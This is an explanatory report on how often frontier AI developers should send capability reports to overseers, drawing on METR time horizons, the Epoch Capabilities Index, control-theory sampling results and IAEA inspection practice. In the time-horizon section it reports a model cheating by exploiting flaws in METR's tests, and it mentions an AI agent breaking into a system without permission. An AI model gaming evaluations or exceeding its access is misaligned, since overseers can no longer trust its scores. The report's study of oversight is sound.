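# How Often AI Developers Must Report Capabilities to Keep Overseers Up to Date

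## What a capability report tells overseers, and when

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and outsiders learn what those systems can do mostly from what the companies report. A *capability report* is a developer's account, written for overseers, of what its models can do, with the evidence. An *overseer* is anyone outside the developer's chain of command who must judge its systems, such as a regulator, a government institute or an independent evaluator. The *frontier* is the highest level of capability any AI system has reached by a given date, whether or not the public can use that system.

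A capability report describes a model as it was when the company tested it, and the company keeps training while it writes up and sends out the results. An overseer who decides in November whether a safeguard is strong enough may be relying on tests from September. The delay doesn't matter if little has changed since then, but if capabilities have risen sharply, the overseer is judging a weaker system than the one the company now runs. How often companies should report, and which events should prompt a report between scheduled dates, depend on how fast capabilities can rise and at what stage of a model's life cycle the rise happens.

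### From training run to public release

A model begins with a *training run*, a continuous computation that usually lasts weeks or months. The run produces the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The company chooses the model's size and sets aside the chips before the run starts, so on the first day it could tell an overseer how much computation (*compute*) it plans to use, but much less about what the model will be able to do.

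During the run, engineers save *checkpoints*, copies of the part-trained model that they can test. Checkpoints give outsiders the earliest evidence of the model's ability and not just its size, though the evidence may be poor. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member developers, cautions that a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) may reveal little about an early model before fine-tuning. After the main run, a company trains the model further. This *post-training* includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. A test of the last checkpoint from the main run may therefore understate the finished model's abilities.

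*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. Staff may use the new model to write code and run experiments while customers still use its predecessor. The frontier of AI capabilities has already advanced, but until the public release, outsiders learn this only if the company tells them or gives an evaluator access.

The *reporting lag* is the time between the date a report describes and the date overseers receive it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations 23 September 2026. It published them 47 days later, on 9 November, in a text that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research,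 had come out four days earlier and called the same snapshot only "Model 3 Early". The lag was close to zero for METR but almost seven weeks for a regulator who relied on its published summary.

### What the report contains

Most of the evidence in a capability report comes from tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or doing AI research without human help. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common designs. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can help an attacker overcome one obstacle that experts think prevents serious harm, for example by guiding a novice through laboratory work. In a threat simulation, novices carry out a mock version of a larger part of an attack, some with the model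 and some without, and testers compare how well the two groups do.

These designs take very different amounts of time. Software can run a benchmark quickly, but a trial with human participants takes longer and requires recruits and experts. A developer that had to report every few weeks would struggle to repeat the human trials for each report. It would have to rely mainly on automated scores and add results from the slower studies when they are ready.

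Scores also depend on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, the software around it or more computing time per answer. A low score can result from poor elicitation even when the model is capable, so a report needs to describe how the model was tested. When METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), access to the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up the surrounding software, and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve what METR published. The arrangement for the October assessment instead allowed Anthropic to redact non-public information and METR to say that information had been redacted. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.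 A regulator who reads only the public version of such a document sees the conclusion but misses much of the evidence for it.

A *system card* is the document a company publishes with a model. It can include many of the same test results as a capability report, and the card for Mythos 5.2 includes METR's summary. But companies write system cards for the public when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one. An *incident report* describes a particular event that did harm or nearly did, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system it had no permission to enter. Incidents sometimes expose an ability that nobody had tested for. But incident reports cannot replace capability reports, because a model can acquire a dangerous ability months before any incident, or without one ever happening.

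### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Overseers need a scale to measure how far the frontier has moved. A single benchmark makes a poor scale because models soon score near the maximum. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks (41 in mid-2026) into one score.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

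expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from published results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the gap between them.

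A one-point gain on the index raises expected scores more on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a shallower slope (0.08, compared with 0.21 for ARC-AGI). As a model goes from 145 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the curve, a single point adds about two percentage points on WeirdML and about five on ARC-AGI.

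A one-point rise is also smaller than the measurement error. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5, the highest scorer in its data of September 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The previous leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7. A gap that small is not evidence of a *jump*, a rise clearly larger than the recent trend predicted for the period. An overseer can learn more from a series of scores, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using such series to detect accelerations.

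A single overall score also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. An overseer worried about automated hacking would want the software figure as well as the total. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall in the informative middle range, so a model has no ECI if no outsider has tested it and its developer keeps its scores private.

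### The time horizon

METR's *time horizon* for a model is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest took people a few seconds, such as identifying which of several files is a shell script. One task of about an hour was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one of eight hours was to write specialised code that makes a trading simulation run much faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and had AI agents attempt them too. For each model they then fitted a curve of the same shape as Epoch AI's, with the probability of success falling as the logarithm of human time rises. The time horizon is the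 task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which was around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the model works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human in the comparison is a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues tested contractors on problems from METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

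The *doubling time* is how long a measure of capability takes to double. When the time horizon doubles, the tasks a model completes 50% of the time are twice as long for a person as before. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has improved by a fixed amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader point that no existing scale guarantees that one more unit always means the same improvement, so a "big leap" on a chart may partly reflect the choice of chart.

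A model's estimated time horizon is less certain than the trend in horizons across models. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, though the model had not changed. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times; the rest had estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. That check did not vary the tasks, however, and METR's change of tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. If the tasks stay the same, an overseer can put more trust in a statement that progress has sped up than in a rule that a model becomes dangerous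 at exactly ten hours.

The measure has also been running out of hard tasks, and by May 2026 METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. METR also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating by exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and the resulting horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. One required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models can apparently keep improving quickly on tasks a computer can check while remaining weak on tasks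 a person has to judge.

### Three sources of surprise

An overseer may be surprised because a company has a model that nobody outside the company knew existed. Better testing of public models would not prevent this, so the overseer needs to hear about a training run or an internal deployment, even if the first notice contains no test results.

A known model may also prove more capable than its developer reported if somebody finds a better way to use it or trains it further. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024. Twenty-five days later it released R1, which it had built by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7, a difference well outside the error ranges. Even an accurate report on V3 would have given an overseer a poor idea of what further training could produce. Changes to the surrounding software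 alone can make a smaller difference. On one set of tasks, METR measured GPT-4o's time horizon at 9.2 minutes with its old testing system and 6.0 minutes with the new one.

Capabilities may also advance faster than overseers expect, even if they know about every model and every test is sound. In January 2026, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about twelve hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the forecast was much too low. METR's estimate was very noisy, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is weak evidence about that one model. Still, Cotra, who follows these measurements professionally, had lost confidence in a twelve-month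 forecast within two months. METR's autumn assessment found that progress inside Anthropic on a benchmark index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

### Reports by calendar and reports by trigger

Under a calendar rule, a developer reports on fixed dates, whether or not anything has happened. The *reporting interval* is the time between one scheduled report and the next. A *trigger* is an event that requires a report regardless of the schedule, such as the start of a training run above a certain size, the first internal use of a new model, or a test score above a set level.

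Reports on a fixed schedule help overseers notice when progress unexpectedly speeds up, because no single event marks that change. If the reports are evenly spaced and use the same tests, overseers can see the rate of progress change, and a missing report is obvious. However, if an event happens the day after a report, the next report won't cover it for almost a whole interval. Requiring a report whenever a specified event occurs removes that wait, but only for events that somebody thought of in advance and that the company notices.

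Triggers also differ in how much measurement they require. The start of a training run or the first day of internal use is easy to date, so it suits hidden models, though it doesn't show what the model can do. A trigger based on a score is closer to what overseers care about, but it has all the faults of the score. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single time horizon, and a rule that required a report for every one-point rise in the ECI would be triggered by measurement error. Catching known models that turn out to be more capable than reported takes more than a launch date or one round of tests. The developer has to retest old models when post-training or elicitation improves, and that improvement has to be the trigger.

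## Theory: how far out of date a report can be

Suppose the reporting interval is T months and the reporting lag is L months. On the day a report arrives, the overseers' information is L months out of date. Just before the next report arrives, T months later, it is L + T months out of date. Its age rises steadily from L to L + T, so the average is L + T/2.

With a lag of one month, yearly reports leave overseers with information that is seven months old on average and thirteen months old at worst. With quarterly reports, it is two and a half months old on average and four months old at worst. Cutting the lag by a month makes the information a month more recent at all times, whereas cutting the interval between reports by a month lowers its average age by only half a month. If reports are slow to arrive, a regulator may gain more by asking for faster delivery than for more frequent reports.

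### How far the frontier moves between reports

If a measure of capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. Just before a new report arrives, the frontier may therefore be ahead of the last report by a factor of

2^((T + L)/D).

METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which makes D about 4.3 months. With a one-month lag, the frontier time horizon can reach about 8 times the last reported value under yearly reporting, 3.1 times under half-yearly reporting, and 1.9 times under quarterly reporting.

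An overseer can also start from the largest gap they are willing to accept, a factor of k, and solve for the interval:

T ≤ D log₂ k − L.

To stay within a factor of 2, the developer must report at least every 3.3 months (the doubling time D of 4.3 months minus the 1-month lag). If the pace doubles, D falls to 2.15 months and the longest acceptable interval falls to about 1.2 months, or five weeks. The interval shrinks by almost two-thirds when D halves because the lag stays the same.

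The answer depends heavily on which years the trend covers. METR's estimates give a doubling time of about 6.5 months from 2019 onward but only 2.9 months since 2024. All the figures below assume a one-month lag.

| Doubling time | Largest gap, yearly reports | Half-yearly | Quarterly | Longest interval for a gap of at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months (trend since 2019) | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 24 weeks |
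| 4.3 months (trend since 2023) | 8.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 14 weeks |
| 2.9 months (trend since 2024) | 22 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 8 weeks |
| 2.15 months (twice the pace since 2023) | 66 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 5 weeks |

The bottom row is plausible, because METR's October assessment found that progress inside Anthropic had become about twice as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, note that METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Applied to the 4.3-month doubling time, a 1.3-times speed-up gives a longest interval of ten weeks, and a 3-times speed-up gives 13 days. These figures are rough, because METR did not measure the speed-up on the time horizon.

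Once the lag L reaches D log₂ k, the target is impossible to meet, however frequent the reports. With the 47-day lag between METR's observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 and their publication, reports about every twelve weeks would still meet the target at the pace since 2023. At twice that pace, reports would have to come at least every 18 days.

The factor of 2 is a choice, and it doesn't stand for a fixed amount of improvement, because Fithian found that some doublings of the time horizon are much easier than others. The formula needs only the doubling time, so an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the result. ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias that would affect it, which is that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. They would finish sooner, making the long tasks look shorter than they are and the growth in horizons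 look slower. The true doubling time would then be shorter than 4.3 months, and the intervals in the table would be too long.

Overseers can also extrapolate from an old report to estimate how much capabilities have grown since. But METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so the expected growth after thirteen months is between 5.5-fold and 13-fold. After four months it is between 1.7-fold and 2.2-fold, which is close enough for many purposes. Extrapolation also fails if the pace changes. If the pace doubled just after the tests for a yearly report, an overseer who expected eightfold growth by the time the next report arrived would underestimate it by a factor of eight. With quarterly reports, the error would be a factor of 1.9.

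### Jumps that arrive at random

Steady growth leaves out the sudden advances that overseers worry about most. A simple way to include them is to let jumps arrive at random, at an average rate of r per year, with each one independent of the rest. Divide an interval of length T (now in years) into n short pieces. The chance of a jump in any one piece is about rT/n, so the chance of no jump in the whole interval is (1 − rT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rT) as the pieces get shorter. The chance of at least one jump is therefore

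1 − e^(−rT).

If there are two jumps a year on average, a rate chosen only for illustration, the chance that an interval between reports contains at least one is 86% for yearly reports, 63% for half-yearly, 39% for quarterly and 15% for monthly. The lower percentages for shorter intervals do not mean fewer jumps over the year. Reporting does not prevent jumps, so twelve monthly intervals still contain two on average, the same as one yearly interval.

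More frequent reports shorten the time before overseers learn of a jump. A jump is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval T between reports, so with a reporting lag of L the average wait is T/2 + L. With a one-month lag, that is seven months for yearly reports and two and a half for quarterly ones. The lag also raises the chance that the overseers' information is wrong on any given day. Just before a quarterly report arrives, the previous one is four months out of date, and the chance of at least one jump in that time is 49%, compared with 39% for the three-month interval alone.

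A jump also uses up part of the gap that overseers were willing to accept. If the jump multiplies capability by J, the longest interval becomes D log₂(k/J) − L. With the 4.3-month doubling time and a limit of 2, a jump of 1.5 cuts the interval from 3.3 months to about three and a half weeks. If the jump is 2 or more, no schedule can keep the gap below 2, though it can limit how long the gap lasts.

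Real jumps are probably less independent than in this model. When one company discovers a better training method, others may copy it within months, so jumps would come in clusters. Jumps may also coincide with events that can trigger a report, such as the first internal use of a new AI model.

### Why a trigger can beat a calendar

Control engineers face a similar choice when they set a sensor to send readings either at fixed times or only when the quantity it measures has changed by a set amount. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares the two for a quantity that wanders at random. In the paper, a controller pushes the quantity back to zero, but the mathematics is the same if a report resets an overseer's error to zero.

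Let x be the difference between the true level of capability and the last reported level. It is zero just after a report, then drifts up or down with no preferred direction. In suitable units, the average of x² after t months is t. If reports come every h months, the mean squared error over an interval is

(1/h) ∫₀ʰ t dt = h/2.

If the developer reports only when x reaches +d or −d, the average wait between reports is d² months, because the average of x² rises by one unit a month and x² equals d² at the moment of reporting.

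The error between reports depends on how much time x spends at each distance from zero. For a random walk that restarts from zero after every report, the distribution is a triangle. It peaks at zero and falls in a straight line to nothing at +d and −d, because x jumps back as soon as it touches either limit. The area under the triangle must be 1, so its height at x is (d − |x|)/d². The mean squared error is then

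2 ∫₀ᵈ x² (d − x)/d² dx = d²/6.

For a fair comparison, both methods should produce the same number of reports on average, which means setting d² equal to h. The trigger then has a mean squared error of h/6, while the fixed schedule has an error of h/2, three times as much. A developer on a fixed schedule would have to report three times as often to match the trigger's accuracy.

Reporting on a calendar produces unnecessary reports when little has changed and too few when a lot has. The trigger also limits the error. Under the calendar, there is a 32% chance that the error just before a report exceeds that limit.

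The result has held up well. Åström and Bernhardsson (2002) revisited it in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesgue sampling for first order stochastic systems*, naming the two sampling methods after two ways of defining an integral. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* later proved that for a single quantity of this kind, no other trigger rule with the same average rate does better, and extended the original result to noisy measurements.

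The advantage depends on limiting the *average* number of reports. Rabi, Moustakides and Baras (2009), in *Adaptive sampling for linear state estimation*, studied a sensor that can send only a fixed number of messages before a deadline. A constant threshold did badly. The best threshold starts wide and narrows as the deadline approaches, because an unused message is useless after it. A regulator with enough staff to read only four reports a year would face a similar problem, because a few eventful months could use up all four.

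Triggers are also harder to assess when several developers report to one regulator. Rabi and Johansson studied control loops that share a channel and lose some messages, and they describe the advantage of triggers in that setting as less well understood. If a new training method spread quickly, several companies might cross their thresholds in the same month, and their reports would queue when the regulator most needed to read them.

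### Steady growth and silent developers

AI capability has mostly risen rather than wandering up and down like a random walk, and under perfectly steady growth the trigger's threefold advantage disappears. If the time horizon doubles every D months, a rule that requires a report at every doubling produces reports on the same dates, and with the same errors, as a calendar with an interval of D months. The trigger would still adjust by itself if the pace changed, producing reports twice as often if capabilities doubled twice as fast.

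Triggers regain most of their advantage if the developer reports departures from a forecast instead of total growth. The overseer and the developer could agree in advance on a predicted path, and the developer would report whenever the measured level differed too much from it. These departures are closer to the random walk in the derivation than total growth is. If departures tend to grow once they begin, triggers may do better still. Åström and Bernhardsson found a larger advantage for unstable systems, in which a deviation grows if nobody corrects it, especially when readings are far apart. AI that speeds up AI research could behave like this, though nobody has shown that it follows their equations.

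The theory also assumes that a sensor measures continuously and perfectly. Åström and Bernhardsson give an approximate formula for how much the error grows when checks happen only at intervals. If the threshold would produce a report every three months on average, checking every nine days instead of continuously raises the mean squared error by about 45%. Nine days is optimistic for the time horizon, which takes METR at least a week or two to measure. A developer could run cheaper automated tests more often, but they would raise false alarms and miss some changes.

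Rabi and colleagues explain that the developer can choose better moments to send a message because it knows more than the overseer about when something has changed. With a reliable trigger, an overseer who hears nothing can infer that x is still inside the agreed limits. But this inference depends on the developer's honesty. If the developer has stopped testing, or has decided that an awkward result doesn't count, the overseer also hears nothing and draws the wrong conclusion.

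Scheduled reports limit the delay when the trigger misses a jump. Suppose the trigger catches a fraction q of jumps and the rest wait for the next scheduled report. If both kinds of report have the same lag, the average delay is L + (1 − q)T/2. With half-yearly reports, a one-month lag and a trigger that catches 80% of jumps, overseers learn of a jump after 1.6 months on average, compared with four months without the trigger. The longest possible delay is still seven months, assuming the developer is honest in the scheduled report. A developer that hides a result to avoid triggering a report may also leave it out of the scheduled one, whatever the value of T.

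### Time left to act

An overseer can have an accurate picture and still be too late. Let W be the time between a model passing some warning level and a model becoming able to do serious harm. Let A be the time overseers need to check the report, decide what to do and put a safeguard in place. In the worst case a model passes the warning level just after the tests for one report, and overseers don't hear of it for T + L months. They can act in time only if

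T + L + A ≤ W.

W depends on the pace of progress. If the warning level is a quarter of the dangerous level, capability must double twice to get from one to the other, so W is 8.6 months at a doubling time of 4.3 months. If overseers need three months to act and the lag is one month, reports must come at least every 4.6 months. If the pace doubles, W falls to 4.3 months and the longest allowable interval between reports falls to 0.3 months, or about nine days. A single jump that doubles capability, with progress otherwise at the ordinary pace, shortens both by the same amount.

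Overseers can respond by setting the warning level lower. At the doubled pace, a warning level at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level would restore the original 4.6 months, but it would produce more warnings about models that turn out to be far from dangerous. Overseers could also prepare their response in advance, which reduces A. If they needed eight months to act at the ordinary pace, even continuous reporting with a one-month lag would leave them too little time.

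### The precedent of nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used this kind of reasoning for decades. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons, and how often they inspect depends partly on how quickly a state could turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary gives both the conversion times and the goals for detecting a diversion.

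| Material | Time to convert it into weapon components | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds, highly enriched uranium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are based on the pessimistic assumption that the state already has every secret facility it needs, has tested the processes, and has built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Even so, the goals don't fully meet the response-time condition. A state could convert stolen plutonium metal in ten days, while the agency aims to detect the theft within a month. Conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, so a finished bomb would take somewhat longer, but the glossary includes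 no separate period for governments to respond.

The agency also separates sudden diversions from gradual ones. It sets the timeliness goals to catch the abrupt removal of a "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It compares a state's records with its stock over a longer accounting period to catch small, repeated removals. AI overseers could similarly require quick notices of jumps in capability and use a consistent series of tests to detect changes in the trend.

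In addition to scheduled reports, the agency uses something close to a trigger. A state must send preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build it, long before there is any material to inspect. The AI equivalent would be a notice when a company commits to a large training run.

Timeliness has been controversial even within nuclear safeguards. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) described a broad range of views on how much of it the IAEA needed, and on whether effort would be better spent on making detection more sensitive. Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. The IAEA usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for each statistical test of nuclear material accounts. At that rate, a monthly AI test would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with 19% for a quarterly test.

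In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA treats detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the path to a weapon. It now designs an approach for each state, taking account of the state's technical capabilities, its cooperation and the agency's experience there. Similarly, a regulator could require more frequent reports from a developer that progresses faster or has a poor record of reporting.

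The comparison fails in several ways. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a state that diverts some has less left in its declared stock. A company can copy a model and still have the original. There is no agreed AI equivalent of 8 kilograms, and the tests that might define one keep changing.

Conversion times are also fairly stable, because they depend on chemistry and metalworking. The nearest equivalent in AI is the time needed to turn an existing model into a dangerous one, and better methods can shorten it without warning. DeepSeek's R1 followed V3 by 25 days. A model already in use inside a company might need no conversion.

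Finally, IAEA inspectors take their own measurements and allow for a state falsifying its records or borrowing material from another plant to hide a shortage. A capability report, by contrast, is the developer's own account. Halving the reporting interval would double the number of reports but give overseers no independent way to check them.

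## Records of training runs: how long new models take to make

The IAEA could base its inspections on how long a state would need to build a weapon. For AI, the comparable figure is how long a company needs to make a new model. The main training run is the stage with the best records. In Epoch AI's list of past runs, GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020, Google's PaLM took 64 days in 2022, and GPT-4 took 95 days. After that, the largest runs stayed at about three months: 100 days for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and 90 for xAI's Grok 3 in early 2025.

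Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). It fitted a line to the logarithm of the training times of 38 models that were among the five largest by compute when they came out. Epoch AI expects the growth to stop when runs reach a limit beyond which they would be a poor use of money. Its median estimate for that limit is 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2, and on the current trend frontier runs would reach it around May 2027.

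### Why a later start can beat a longer run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline X years away. The developer buys chips, starts training and continues until the deadline. Chips improve every year, so a later start buys more computing power per dollar but leaves less time to use it. If computing power per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, a run that lasts R years starts after X − R years and yields, per dollar, an amount of compute proportional to

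R e^(g(X − R)).

The derivative with respect to R is e^(g(X − R)) (1 − gR), which is zero when

R = 1/g.

The best length for a training run depends only on the rate of improvement, g, and not on the deadline. If more than 1/g years remain before the deadline, the developer gains by waiting, because better chips more than make up for the lost training time.

Better training methods reward waiting too, as long as the developer has to fix the method at the start of the run. The quantity to maximise is then *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of training methods, and the two growth rates add up. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues put the rate for chips at 0.28 and the rate for methods at 0.54, which corresponds to methods becoming 1.7 times as efficient each year. The sum is 0.82, so the longest sensible run was 1.22 years, or about 15 months. Epoch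 AI's later estimate has chips improving 1.35 times a year and methods 3 times:

R = 1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1 / (0.30 + 1.10) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

The rate for chips hardly changed, so faster progress in methods accounts for nearly all of the drop from 15 months to 9.

A developer whose deadline is 18 months away gets 18 months of training at today's efficiency if it starts at once. If it waits until 8.6 months remain, better chips and methods together make training three times as efficient, so the run is equivalent to almost 26 months at today's efficiency. If it waits until only three months remain, the run is equivalent to about 17 months.

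Newer inputs would lower the limit again. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year for training methods and data together, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. With those figures, the formula gives a limit of 4.4 months, or 2.8 to 11 months across the interval. The evidence for the tenfold figure is weak, as the post stresses. The figure also includes better post-training, which a developer can apply after the main run without starting again, so 4.4 months is probably too short. Still, the three-month runs of 2023 to 2025 may already have been closer to the limit than Epoch AI's trend suggests.

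The limit is also soft. Under the same formula, a run twice the best length yields 26% less effective compute than the best run, and a run half the best length yields 18% less. With the growth rates of 2022, Sevilla and colleagues get a limit of 6.5 months if a developer with a growing budget has to buy all its chips at the start, and 10.2 months if it can add chips part-way through.

Past runs are more consistent with the limit than with the reasoning behind it. Critics of the argument checked it against 95 runs and found that developers had used chips that were two and a half years old on average, which roughly halved the computing power they got per dollar. Developers also got far more compute per dollar from longer runs than from shorter ones, so most could have gained by training for longer. New chips arrive every year or two, so a developer that waits a month usually gets the same chip.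 The formula also ignores that a developer keeps its chips after the run and can use them for something else.

Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. It still expects training runs to last at most about a year. That seems right, since a company in a hurry has a reason to stop sooner than the formula recommends and hardly any reason to continue longer.

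For reporting, though, an upper bound on training time is less useful than a lower bound, because overseers need to know how soon after the start of a run a model can be finished. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At full theoretical speed, it could repeat GPT-4's main run in about four hours and Grok 3's in less than three days. Real training reaches only part of that speed, but a run large enough to have set a record in 2025 no longer has to take months.

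### New models without a longer main run

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how that could happen. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for the main run as for post-training. From around September 2024, new techniques for "reasoning" models made extra post-training at least as valuable as extra compute in the main run. In the paper's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on the main run and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with a $20 million main run and the same $2 million of post-training.

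OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and its competitors were catching up. An overseer who asked for a report only when a training run broke the record for compute would have received nothing about GPT-5. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, partly because the compute used for post-training was growing too fast to stay small relative to the main run. On one estimate, developers could scale up post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from a hundredth of the main run's compute to the same amount in eight months.

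Overseers cannot watch post-training alone, because the main run still matters. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's base models, the products of the main run, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the prediction error (on a logarithmic scale) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The faster trend covers less than a year of models from one company.

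SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offers the clearest recent example of a short cycle. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Grok 4.6 followed 35 days later, on 12 August, and scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, compared with 56 for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) attributes the improvement to a longer "supplemental" training run with better data and methods, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company doesn't say outright that it kept the same base model, but its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes the model as an extension of Grok 4.5 in the same family and gives January 2026 as the cutoff for the main run's data.

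The supplemental training used data from as late as June. After generating the last of that data, the company therefore took between six and ten weeks to finish the training, run the tests and release the model.

Grok 4.7 came out 40 days after Grok 4.6, and according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) it has a new, larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run. SpaceXAI almost certainly didn't do all of that in 40 days, so it must have been training the larger model while it finished and released the smaller one. Release dates are therefore a much better guide to how often the public gets a new model than to how long each one took to make.

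Developers publish little about how many days reinforcement learning runs take. Microsoft AI (2026) reports sustaining such runs for thousands of steps while training MAI-Thinking-1, but steps can't be converted to days without knowing how long each one takes. BestHub's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* provides weaker evidence. It reported around the start of June 2026 that an xAI model was entering fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning to follow in days and a release in two to three weeks. If that model became Grok 4.5, as its size suggests, the last stages took between five and six weeks, about twice as long as planned. DeepSeek released R1 25 days after V3, though it may have started work on R1 before V3 came out. Six weeks is a reasonable working figure for a fast post-training cycle, but it is based on very few cases.

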